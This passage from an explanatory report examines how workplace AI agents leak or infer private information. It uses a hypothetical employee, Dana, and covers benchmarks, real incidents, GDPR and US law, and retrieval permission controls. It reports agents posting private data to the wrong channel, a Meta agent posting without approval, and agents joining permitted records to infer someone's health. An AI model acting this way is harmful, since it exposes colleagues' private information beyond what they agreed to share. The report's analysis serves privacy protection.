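| Mireshghallah and colleagues | An outside party, such as a landlord or doctor | GPT-5, imitating people with three attitudes to privacy | Facts leaked at least once over all tasks and five attempts |

Gupta and colleagues also look for unsuitable facts in the summary an agent prepares before its decision and in messages between agents. Violations at this earlier stage may not appear in the final answer.

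None of the four benchmarks requires an agent to discover a secret by combining records. A task may need facts from several places, but each forbidden fact already exists as a separate item. None of the four would test whether an agent infers Dana's treatment from leave dates and receipts, although TOP-Bench covers conclusions of that kind. In three of the studies, the user sends the information to somebody else, whereas Dana's manager both asks the question and reads the answer. PiSAs is the closest match to Dana's case because it examines what the agent gathers for the person making the decision.

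The results also differ in age. Newer models have superseded all those in the main CI-Work and CIMemories comparisons, including GPT-5, and the leading models in AgentCIBench's main test. PiSAs has the most recent models of the four studies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though newer versions of both have since come out. Newer models did not consistently do better in its tests. As single agents, Kimi K3 used fewer unsuitable facts than Kimi K2.5, and GPT-6 Astra fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Fable 5.1 did no better than Claude Sonnet 5.

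In CI-Work, three office workers with privacy training checked a fifth of the cases and agreed with 82.5%, 91.5% and 95.0% of the labels. Fu and colleagues consider their leakage rates a lower bound, because when the judge differed from the human majority, it had usually missed a leak. That reasoning covers only whether a fact appeared in a message, so the true rate could be lower if some of the facts were acceptable to share.

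Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of Gupta and colleagues' labels for suitability and 80.6% of those for access. In 80 of the 81 disagreements about suitability, the reviewers would have allowed a fact that the benchmark forbade. Goel and Gurevych report high agreement between people and their scoring system. That comparison covered whether an item had leaked, not whether the agent should have withheld it. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 imitate three attitudes and scored a fact only when it gave the same answer under all three. This avoided many disputes but left about 38% of the pairings of fact and task unscored. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test.

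Goel and Gurevych recommend that anyone deploying an agent adapt the scenarios and norms to the people it will serve. For Dana's employer, that would mean agreeing with staff on what the agent may share about an absence with a manager, with a director and in a team channel, and then testing the agent repeatedly against that list.

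## Leaks from deployed workplace assistants

Workplace assistants have leaked information in actual use as well as in researchers' tests. Few cases are documented, and most come from news reports and vendors' notices. None shows an assistant joining records that its user could already read and telling the user what they revealed together, as the agent did in Dana's case.

Some of the best-known leaks are security flaws that an outsider has to exploit. Examples are EchoLeak (2025), which John mentions, and SearchLeak, the subject of Underhill (2026), *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. None of the other cases involved an attacker.

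### An invitation that nobody cancelled

A doctor left an Ontario hospital in 2023. In September 2024 he signed up for Otter.ai, an assistant that joins online meetings and transcribes them, and gave it access to his calendar. The calendar still held a recurring invitation to the hospital's hepatology rounds, where staff discuss patients with liver disease. He had used a personal email address for hospital business, so closing his hospital account did not remove him from the invitation list (Scassa, *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*).

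The software joined the meeting even though the doctor did not attend. It then emailed a summary and a link to the full transcript to all 65 people on the invitation, disclosing seven patients' health details. According to the privacy commissioner's letter, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the hospital discovered the recording only because of that email.

The invitation worked, so the software technically had permission to enter, though nobody at the hospital had meant to grant it. The software did not need to join any records, because the discussion it transcribed already contained everything it disclosed.

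This case is unusually well documented because the hospital reported itself. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks*, it notified the commissioner on 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting. DWW's *An Otter disaster* adds that the hospital cancelled the invitation, told everyone to delete their copies, and notified the patients or, where possible, their estates.

Michael Bargury, whose company monitors corporate agents, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. He did not name any of the cases.

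### What employers report about permissions

Surveys suggest that organisations often forget to remove access to files. Syskit, which sells governance tools for Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people who manage the software at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that 76% of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% of respondents had thoroughly reviewed permissions first. About a third had files shared with "Everyone", and a similar share said former employees' files were still available to current users.

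Syskit also found that 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could open sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. Missing the one-hour mark may not indicate a problem, since a company with its permissions in order might still need an afternoon to document them.

CoreView, which sells security and governance tools for Microsoft 365, surveyed security leaders and found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over security concerns. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 73% of those organisations, or about half of all those surveyed, cited the fear that AI would surface confidential information.

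Three-quarters of top executives had ordered a delay to a rollout, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView's chief executive thinks this is because senior leaders can see what the AI would bring up. A simpler explanation is that they have more authority to stop a rollout.

The two surveys may be consistent. Most of Syskit's respondents were already using such tools, but Syskit counted pilots, and an organisation can delay a full rollout while a small group tries the software.

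*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a third survey, which covered agents directly. It polled 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, and the article includes comment from Illumio, a security software vendor. About a quarter of respondents said that during the past year an agent had accessed data it should not have seen, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

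Each of these vendors sells a remedy for the problem. Even if their figures are accurate, they measure overly wide access, or the fear of it, and not cases where an agent combined records that its user was supposed to be able to read.

### Errors in the software

Microsoft lets employers label emails and files, for example as "Confidential", and write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a given label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the policy worked. The author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which still confirmed that the message existed.

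In early 2026 a coding error caused the policy to fail in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could summarise labelled emails there. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the error gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The full statement, in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, concedes that Copilot should have excluded the messages. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls the defence technically true but beside the point, because the employer had withheld permission from the software, regardless of what the user was allowed to read.

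As TechRepublic says, this was a failure, though Microsoft is right that it was limited. The messages were in the user's own mailbox, and the summaries went to that user. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the affected folders presumably held whole threads, including incoming mail, so the messages may have included other people's words. None of these accounts mentions Copilot combining a labelled email with other records to reach a new conclusion.

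A different error may have exposed one company's data to another. On 1 May 2025 Asana, a project-management service, launched a connector that let assistants such as ChatGPT query its customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. According to UpGuard (2025), a security vendor, the connector had a bug, apparently from the start, that could show one organisation's projects and tasks to users in another. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the connector offline and notified customers on 16 June.

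Asana had no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Any such view would have broken everyone's rules, so the case has little in common with Dana's. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of more than 130,000 customers were affected. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the connector, so that number may count companies whose data could have been exposed rather than those whose data reached someone else.

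To find out more, Asana offered customers their logs and asked them to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Asana therefore relied partly on the recipients to recognise a leak.

### The wrong channel

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The bot posted his balances in his company's executive channel on Slack, under Mac's name. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, describes the post as a "monthly financial audit" that itemised Mac's spending on a home gym in a barn, including the septic tank drains. Mac published screenshots of the conversation that followed, in which he swore at the bot and it apologised.

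Reports differ on the cause of the Grok Bot leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links it to several agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. Both explanations could be true, but if the bot only confused two names, separating the agents would not prevent a repeat.

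Mac had given the bot access to the account, so it was authorised to read the data, and the harm came from where it sent the result. This is the closest real counterpart to the benchmarks in which an agent writes to the wrong recipient. The case doesn't show a harmful join, because a bank statement alone would reveal the balances and most of the spending. Mac was also in a much better position than Dana, because he was both the user and the subject and could see the post.

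An employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without approval, although only the engineer was meant to see it, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. The answer was wrong, and by following it the employee made large amounts of company and user data available to engineers who had no permission to see it.

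Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that Meta confirmed the incident, which lasted about two hours and triggered a high-severity internal alert. The agent's misdirected answer contained only technical advice. Sensitive data became visible because a person acted on that advice and changed who could see the data. None of the accounts suggests that the agent had read or joined the data.

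### No confirmed case of the pure failure

In a pure contextual integrity failure, every read is authorised and the harm comes from joining the records. None of the five documented cases qualifies, because no published account of them describes a harmful join. Mac's case is also the only one in which both the user and the agent clearly had permission to read what leaked.

| Case | Main cause | Was the read authorised? | Who received the information | How it became known |
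|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario hospital, 2024 | A permission nobody removed | The invitation allowed it, but the hospital had not intended it | 65 people on an invitation | The software emailed everyone, and the hospital reported the breach |
| Asana, 2025 | Software error between customers | No | Possibly users at other companies | Asana found the bug and notified customers |
| Copilot, 2026 | Software error | For the user, but not for Copilot | The user | Customers complained to Microsoft |
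| Meta, 2026 | Misdirected, mistaken advice that an employee followed | Not for the engineers who gained access | Engineers without permission | The Information saw an internal incident report |
| Grok Bot, 2026 | Wrong destination | Yes | Executives at Mac's company | Mac wrote about it publicly |

The closest match to Dana's case is a practice that Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, describes with approval. In May 2026 he said on a podcast that the AI agent in Slack, which Salesforce owns, reads every direct message and channel in a company to find problems and frustrations. Briefs (2026) reports that Benioff uses it to learn what staff are complaining about. Slack's policy is that the company owns everything in its workspace, so the permission system presumably allows the agent to read all of it.

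Under contextual integrity, the flow still needs justification. An employee who complains to a colleague in a direct message has chosen one recipient, and a summary for the chief executive adds another. However, a summary of complaints across a large company might identify nobody and could help the employees who made them. Briefs does not report that the agent exposed any particular person. Benioff also has a product to promote and may have overstated how thorough it is.

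In a smaller case, a company called Secret Lab complains on hey.paris that its bank, CBA, gave a stranger the phone number of one of its directors. The stranger had asked for the number of Secretlab, which makes chairs, and a bank employee looked it up with ChatGPT and passed on the answer. This false match resembles the errors of software that merges people by name, but it involved a single lookup, and the only account comes from the customer who complained.

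### Whether such failures are rare or hidden

Harmful joins may be rare at work. Many requests have nothing to do with a colleague's private life, and an agent may never open the records that would reveal something. High leakage rates in benchmarks don't refute this, because researchers designed those cases so that something could leak.

A failure that is rare per request can still happen often when an assistant has many users. Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats in February 2026, according to Office365ITPros. Nobody has measured how often its answers expose information about someone by joining records, but suppose for illustration that one in a million does. If each user made one request per working day, there would be 15 such answers a day, or about 3,750 in a year of 250 working days.

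The known cases all had some visible sign that something was wrong. In one, sixty-five people received an email about a meeting they hadn't known anyone was recording. In another, Copilot summarised messages that carried a label forbidding it. Dana's case has no such sign, because Dana doesn't know that anyone asked a question and only the manager sees the answer. To the manager, it looks like a helpful explanation of why an analyst keeps taking Tuesdays off.

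This difference could easily distort the public record. Suppose half of all posts to a wrong channel become public, but only one in a thousand private answers does. If there were 20 such posts and 400 private answers that exposed someone, we would expect to hear about ten of the posts and 0.4 of the answers. Most of the time we would hear of no private answers, although they were 20 times as common.

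#### What a log can reveal

An employer that suspected a problem might start with its access logs. In Dana's case, the logs would show only that the manager's agent opened four stores, all with permission, so an alarm for forbidden reads would not go off. A reviewer would need to compare the agent's answer with its sources and notice a conclusion that none of them stated. This comparison would still miss any conclusion that the agent acted on but did not state.

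Many employers lack even the first part of this record. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The records may also be unreliable. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot had drawn criticism some months earlier for a glitch that allowed false audit logs.

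Excess access should be easier to detect than improper inferences from permitted files, because an administrator can find it by checking settings. Yet in Syskit's survey, 39% of organisations had confirmed a Microsoft 365 incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, and another 51% suspected one but had not confirmed it. If half of them cannot tell whether somebody opened a file they shouldn't have, they are unlikely to notice when somebody infers something they shouldn't know from files they are allowed to open.

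Surveys can't fill this gap either, because a security manager at Dana's employer could truthfully answer that no agent had accessed data it shouldn't have.

#### Whether anyone would report it

An employer that did discover the join might not regard it as an incident. Microsoft defended the Copilot error by saying that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see, and Dana's employer could say the same about all four stores. The Ontario hospital could not, because a former employee's software had recorded patients' details. Incident handlers who define a breach as unauthorised access have no reason to report a case in which all the access was authorised.

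Employers also keep quiet about failures they do recognise. A quarter of the respondents in Zorz's report had an agent that reached the wrong data within a year, which would be about 275 organisations. Some of those incidents were probably trivial, but public accounts name very few organisations by comparison.

Of the three explanations, lack of detection has the most support. It follows from how agents and logs work, and it would limit reporting even where the law or company policy required it, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. It does not show that harmful joins are common, since the public record would look much the same whether they happened to ten employees a year or ten thousand.

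An employer could get a better estimate by sampling. Some workplace agents keep a trace of each run, so reviewers could sample 1,000 past requests that involved colleagues and check each answer against the records the agent had read. If they found no harmful joins, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%, assuming they would have recognised one. At 100,000 such requests a year, there could still be up to about 300 cases. The check would itself intrude on colleagues' privacy, because the reviewers would learn whatever the agent had worked out about them.

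## Legal limits on combining records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds almost every organisation that handles personal data, and it limits how an organisation can use the data based on why it collected them. An employee whose employer's retrieval agent combined their records could therefore complain to a regulator. US federal privacy law regulates particular holders of data, such as government agencies and hospitals, and leaves most private employers free to combine the records they hold. In most of the United States, the same employee would struggle to name a law that the employer had broken.

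### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the legal principle that an organisation may not use personal data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires the organisation to collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use, the organisation must consider five factors listed in Article 6(4) when deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

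The two joins need this test, but it isn't needed when a manager uses the leave calendar to arrange cover, because human resources keeps the calendar for that purpose.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Using parking receipts to work out Dana's treatment | Using the leave calendar to identify Dana's survey response |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak: finance collects receipts to repay costs, not to predict absences | None: arranging cover does not involve finding out who complained |
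| Context of collection, including the relationship between the parties | Dana had to submit receipts to be repaid, by an employer that controls Dana's pay | Staff answered on the promise that managers would not learn who wrote what |
| Nature of the data | Travel costs, which become information about health | A confidential complaint about a manager |
| Possible consequences | Dana may lose work because of a suspected illness | The manager may retaliate |
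| Safeguards | None: the answer names Dana | The survey office removed the names, and the join restores one |

All five factors count against both joins. The employer could describe its purposes more broadly and argue that it collects both receipts and leave dates for "managing staff", so the purpose of the receipts has not changed. EU regulators rejected this argument in a 2013 opinion, which gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose too vague to satisfy the rule.

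Checking expense claims against the leave calendar for fraud would probably pass the test, because it is closely linked to finance's original purpose of repaying genuine costs.

The GDPR also treats statistical work as compatible by default. An employer could rely on this to count how many staff take leave on Tuesdays. But a recital excludes results that support decisions about a particular person, and both conclusions about Dana would support such decisions.

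### Data minimisation

Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The staffing plan needed only the leave calendar, so the agent read too much when it opened the other three stores, and this would be true even if it had found nothing there. The manager's permission to open the receipts does not make them necessary for the plan.

But necessity depends on how the employer defines the purpose. If the purpose is to answer whatever managers ask, the agent can't determine which records are relevant until it has searched them. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a disagreement among the people the office consulted. Many wanted organisations to choose in advance what an agent may open for each purpose. Some thought access could widen as the agent proved reliable, while others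 preferred broad access from the start because more context improves the results. The ICO itself says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

### Health data that nobody recorded

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other special categories, such as data revealing religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Parking receipts do not look like health data, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the categories broadly. In *OT* (2022), it considered a Lithuanian rule that put the names of officials' partners on a public website. The Court held that the names fell under Article 9 because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though a customer might be buying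 for somebody else. The Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer.

In the invented figures used earlier for Dana, the leave dates alone made treatment 17% likely, and adding the receipts raised that to 67%. The Court has not set a percentage threshold, but an agent that tells a manager "Dana is probably having treatment" is very likely processing health data. It is less clear whether the leave dates alone count. If a pattern of Tuesdays off were health data by itself, much of any leave calendar would be too, and employers could hardly keep one. A workable reading would apply Article 9 once the employer uses the dates to learn about someone's health, though the judgments do not clearly establish this.

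This part of the law also applies when the agent works out the treatment pattern but leaves it out of the plan, a case that was doubtful under contextual integrity. Deriving and storing the conclusion is processing, whether or not anybody reads it. The employer would therefore need an exception, such as explicit consent, which Dana has not given. An employer may also process health data to meet its duties under employment law, or to have a doctor assess whether somebody is fit to work, but the manager was doing neither.

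### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The Court of Justice addressed the large-scale combination of data in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had objected in 2019 that people could use Facebook only if they let the company combine their Facebook activity with data from its other services, such as Instagram, and from outside websites and apps.

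The Court held that Facebook could be processing special-category data when it linked a user's account to visits to sites such as dating sites. It did not matter whether the resulting information was correct or whether the company had wanted it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition on processing special-category data covers the whole set.

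The Court also rejected or narrowed several justifications for combining data. A company can rely on its contract with users only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service. Facebook being free did not mean users should expect it to use their data to personalise advertising without consent. Users could validly consent despite the company's dominant position, but they had to be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the service entirely.

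Much of this helps Dana. Leaving an employer is harder than leaving Facebook, and the ruling on accuracy means that a false conclusion about Dana's health would also be covered. However, the Court addressed legal grounds for processing and special categories of data, not the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It also stressed the potentially unlimited scale of Facebook's data, whereas the inference about Dana uses a handful of entries.

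KC and colleagues cite this judgment when they leave joins inside one company to data-protection law. The law does apply, but it can be enforced only once somebody notices the join. Facebook described its practice in its terms of use, which a regulator read, whereas nobody told Dana about the staffing plan.

### What regulators have said about retrieval and agents

DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes retrieval-augmented generation as both helping and threatening purpose limitation. It can help because the documents stay outside the language model, where an organisation can divide them by department and control who searches each part. Staff who use the system for several purposes need several roles, and the organisation must ensure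 that they have the right one before they search. When arranging cover, Dana's manager would then search in that role and not in the role used to approve expenses.

The DSK also asks organisations to check whether converting documents into embeddings still serves the purpose they collected them for, because the conversion prepares the text for a language model and makes it searchable by meaning. Dana's employer might therefore have to make this check for the receipts before anyone asks a question.

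The DSK warns that the model may link retrieved personal data with personal data from its training. This could breach purpose limitation without any sign in the answer, so the DSK wants organisations to consider countermeasures at the design stage. In Dana's case, the link is between two workplace data stores, but it can be just as invisible.

The guidance covers searches of embedded text but not systems that query applications or relational databases, which an agent would probably use to read a leave calendar or a badge log. A footnote does mention agents that run several searches in a row to find passages that are logically related but not close in meaning. The DSK presents this as a way to get more complete answers, but an agent would link a missed meeting to a hospital car park in the same way. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short note from Bavaria's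 data protection commissioner (Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz), defines retrieval more widely and includes databases and knowledge graphs as sources.

The ICO's report addresses agents directly. It warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks, and that agents may reuse information collected for something else or infer special-category data even when the task does not involve any. An organisation should assess beforehand whether its agent could make such inferences. If so, it needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition, and must tell people this could happen. Alternatively, it could restrict the agent's ability to infer and use such data. A notice to staff would therefore not be enough for Dana's employer, which would still lack an Article 9 condition.

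The report has limited authority because the ICO describes the series it belongs to as early thinking, not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO plans a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The legal duties already apply because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

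### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. None is law yet. The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that.

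The most disputed amendment would have changed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the Commission's text, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily be personal. In a joint opinion in February, the board of Europe's data protection authorities and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council's position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

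A narrower definition might not have made much difference to Dana, because the employer holds both the survey and the leave calendar and can identify the author on its own. A narrower definition would have mattered more for an outside firm that analysed the comments without access to the calendar.

Another proposal would create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that turns up incidentally when organisations develop or operate AI. An employer might argue that a conclusion about Dana's health was incidental to planning cover. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* describes the exception as covering "incidental and residual" processing and supports its aim, subject to several improvements. A draft from the Cypriot presidency of the Council would have excluded data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification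 of GDPR*. It would also have required organisations that could not erase the data to protect it against further processing. An agent that reports Dana's treatment to a manager is processing the data further, so the exception would fit poorly even if it became law in that form.

A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data rights, according to a November 2026 article by Muna Turki included in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of news coverage. The article gives the example of Uber drivers, who have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Dana could make the same kind of request to find out what the agent had recorded.

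### American rules by sector

The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record from their filing systems without written consent unless an exception applies. One exception allows an agency's own staff to see records they need for their duties. Another allows "routine uses", which the Act defines as uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. This compatibility test resembles the European one, but the Act lists no factors for judging compatibility, and each agency announces its own routine uses in public notices.

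The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires a federal agency to sign an agreement with another agency before the two run a matching programme, which compares records by computer. The agreement must state the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved, the expected results and when the agencies will destroy the data. A board within each federal agency involved must approve the agreement, and Congress and the public can read it. An agency that finds a match generally has to verify it independently, notify the person and allow time to contest it before cutting a benefit. Such checks would have helped Sergio Ramirez, the car buyer whom a credit agency confused with somebody on a Treasury list.

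These rules cover a narrow set of joins, mainly those used to check eligibility for federal benefits, recover overpayments or compare federal personnel and payroll records. They exempt many statistical, tax and law-enforcement matches. Even if Dana worked for a federal agency, the rules probably wouldn't cover the staffing plan, because the Act also exempts routine matches of personnel records not meant to lead to action against staff.

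HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more patient information than the purpose requires. A hospital must identify which staff need which kinds of information and limit their access accordingly. The rule does not apply when clinicians share information for treatment. It would restrict an agent that searched the files of the hospital treating Dana, but it would not restrict Dana's employer, which is not a healthcare provider. The rule also does not cover the employment records a hospital keeps on its own staff.

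An ordinary private employer therefore has no federal duty to justify using records for a new purpose, sign a matching agreement, verify a match or limit its agent to the minimum necessary information. The Americans with Disabilities Act comes closest to helping Dana. It restricts the medical questions employers can ask employees and requires employers to keep the answers in separate, confidential files. But the manager asked Dana nothing, and the agent drew its conclusion from receipts. The Act's ban on discrimination would help if Dana lost a project because of a real or suspected disability and found out that this was the reason.

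California is an exception, because its consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023. Under that law, a business may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Dana could make much the same argument there as in Europe.

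### Governments that joined their records

The largest documented examples of joining records across domains come from governments. The cases below involve officials, conventional matching software and file transfers rather than retrieval agents, so they show how courts treat such joins but not how agents behave.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law let authorities link 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. An intermediary replaced names with codes, matched the files and applied a risk model. The identities in the flagged cases were then restored, and the labour inspectorate analysed these cases and reported those it thought deserved investigation.

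In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside could check whether a flag was justified. The law also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The court saw a risk of discrimination too, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. Under the judgment, governments may still link records, but they need safeguards in proportion to how much they link.

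In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 20 March 2025 to eliminate "information silos", with the stated purpose of finding waste, fraud and abuse. It required agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, to share and consolidate those records within and between agencies, and to seek unfettered access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Agencies were to do this to the maximum extent consistent with law, so the order did not repeal the Privacy Act.

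Lawsuits followed over several kinds of record, including some disputes that had begun before the order.

| Records | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Social Security | A Maryland judge barred the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) from personal records because it had not shown why it needed them. The Supreme Court lifted that order in June 2025 while the case continued. |
| Education, personnel and Treasury | A federal appeals court overturned a similar order in August 2025. It doubted that the plaintiffs had standing and thought DOGE staff could plausibly need broad access to modernise computer systems. |
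| Tax | One Washington judge declined in May 2025 to block an agreement to share addresses with immigration officers. Another halted the sharing in November, after the tax agency had supplied about 47,000 addresses. |
| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | A California judge stopped immigration officers from using the suing states' data in August 2025, then in December allowed the sharing of basic details such as addresses. |

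The first two disputes were largely about the meaning of "need". The Maryland judge wanted a reason for access to each kind of record, while the appeals court thought a broad task could justify broad access. Dana's manager could make the appeals court's argument for an agent that has to search everything to plan well.

Access can also lead to unauthorised use. In January 2026 the government told the Maryland court that a DOGE team member at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to examine state voter rolls for fraud. The agency said it had not found evidence that the group received its data.

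The federal government has joined citizenship and Social Security records so that states can check their voter rolls. In October 2025, Texas announced that such a check of more than 18 million voters had flagged 2,724 as possible non-citizens. Travis County officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship. Voting is not a federal benefit, so the verification duty in the 1988 Act does not clearly protect voters who are wrongly flagged.

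### Legal purpose and contextual integrity

Purpose limitation and contextual integrity lead to the same conclusion in Dana's case. Under both, obtaining data properly does not entitle an organisation to use it however it likes. Article 6(4) also mentions the context of collection and the relationship between the parties. But as KC and colleagues point out, a legal purpose does not correspond exactly to the theory's actors, information types and transmission principles. The organisation also declares its own purposes, within legal limits, while norms come from the social setting.

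The law can permit a flow that is questionable under contextual integrity. Suppose the survey office had promised that only its own staff would read the comments, and then gave them to university researchers studying morale. The GDPR treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. A draft of the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) confirms that such research should not need the five-factor test. Purpose limitation would therefore not stop the transfer, although the separate duty to process data fairly might. Under contextual integrity, the transfer would need its own justification because it breaks the terms on which staff answered. The value of the research might justify it, but the evaluator would have to weigh that value against the damage to the next survey.

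The law can also restrict a flow that contextual integrity would accept. Suppose Dana tells the team about the treatment and asks everyone to plan around it, and the manager has the agent combine Dana's message with the leave calendar. Dana chose the recipients and the terms, so the flow fits the norms. But the message contains health data, and telling eight colleagues does not legally make that data public. Unless employment law gives the employer a duty that requires this use, the employer would probably need Dana's explicit consent, which a casual message may not provide. European regulators also doubt that employees can usually consent freely to an employer's request. The manager could avoid the problem by asking Dana which dates to block out and giving the agent only those.

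## Controls before and after retrieval

Dana's employer can try to prevent a harmful join by limiting what the agent reads or by checking what it does with the results. A good control would stop the agent from telling the manager about Dana's treatment or naming Dana as the author of the survey complaint. It would still let the agent write a staffing plan and check whether anyone had claimed expenses for a day they were on leave.

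### Permission checks and search ranking

The simplest way to limit what an agent can read is to keep each organisational domain's records in a separate store with its own login. An agent that can't log in to the survey store can't find anything there. This creates extra administration for the employer, as well as duplicate copies, because several departments often need the same document.

The alternative is one shared index with permission checks, where the timing of the check matters. Software that checks before it searches considers only documents the user may read, while software that checks afterwards picks the best matches from the whole index and then removes the forbidden ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems and concluded that late checks are far riskier. In one of those studies, searching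 first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of ordinary queries. In another, a database that enforced permissions itself reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

A filter applied after retrieval can leak information even if it removes every forbidden document, because those documents have already affected the results. Suppose a manager searches for "Dana complaint", the software fetches the ten best matches, and the filter removes seven. The manager receives three results instead of ten and can guess that there are seven documents on the subject they aren't allowed to see.

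The order of the remaining results can also reveal information. Keyword search gives rare words more weight, often with a formula such as ln(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of documents in the index and *d* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the manager searches for "Dana hearing" and is allowed to read only two of the matching documents, one that mentions Dana and one that mentions a hearing.

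| | Weight of "Dana" | Weight of "hearing" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents, of which 5 mention Dana and 20 a hearing | ln(10,000/5) = 7.6 | ln(10,000/20) = 6.2 | The document about Dana |
| After human resources files 45 confidential documents that mention Dana | ln(10,045/50) = 5.3 | ln(10,045/20) = 6.2 | The document about a hearing |

The manager's two documents have not changed, but they have swapped places in the search results. A single swap is weak evidence because other new documents could cause it. Somebody who repeated the search every week would learn more. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that retrieval scores can reveal whether a particular document exists.

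To prevent both leaks, the software has to compute the shortlist and the word weights only from documents the user may read. This takes more computing because users have different permissions. Embedding search avoids the leak through word weights because each score depends only on the query and one document, but it can still return a list short enough to suggest that results were removed.

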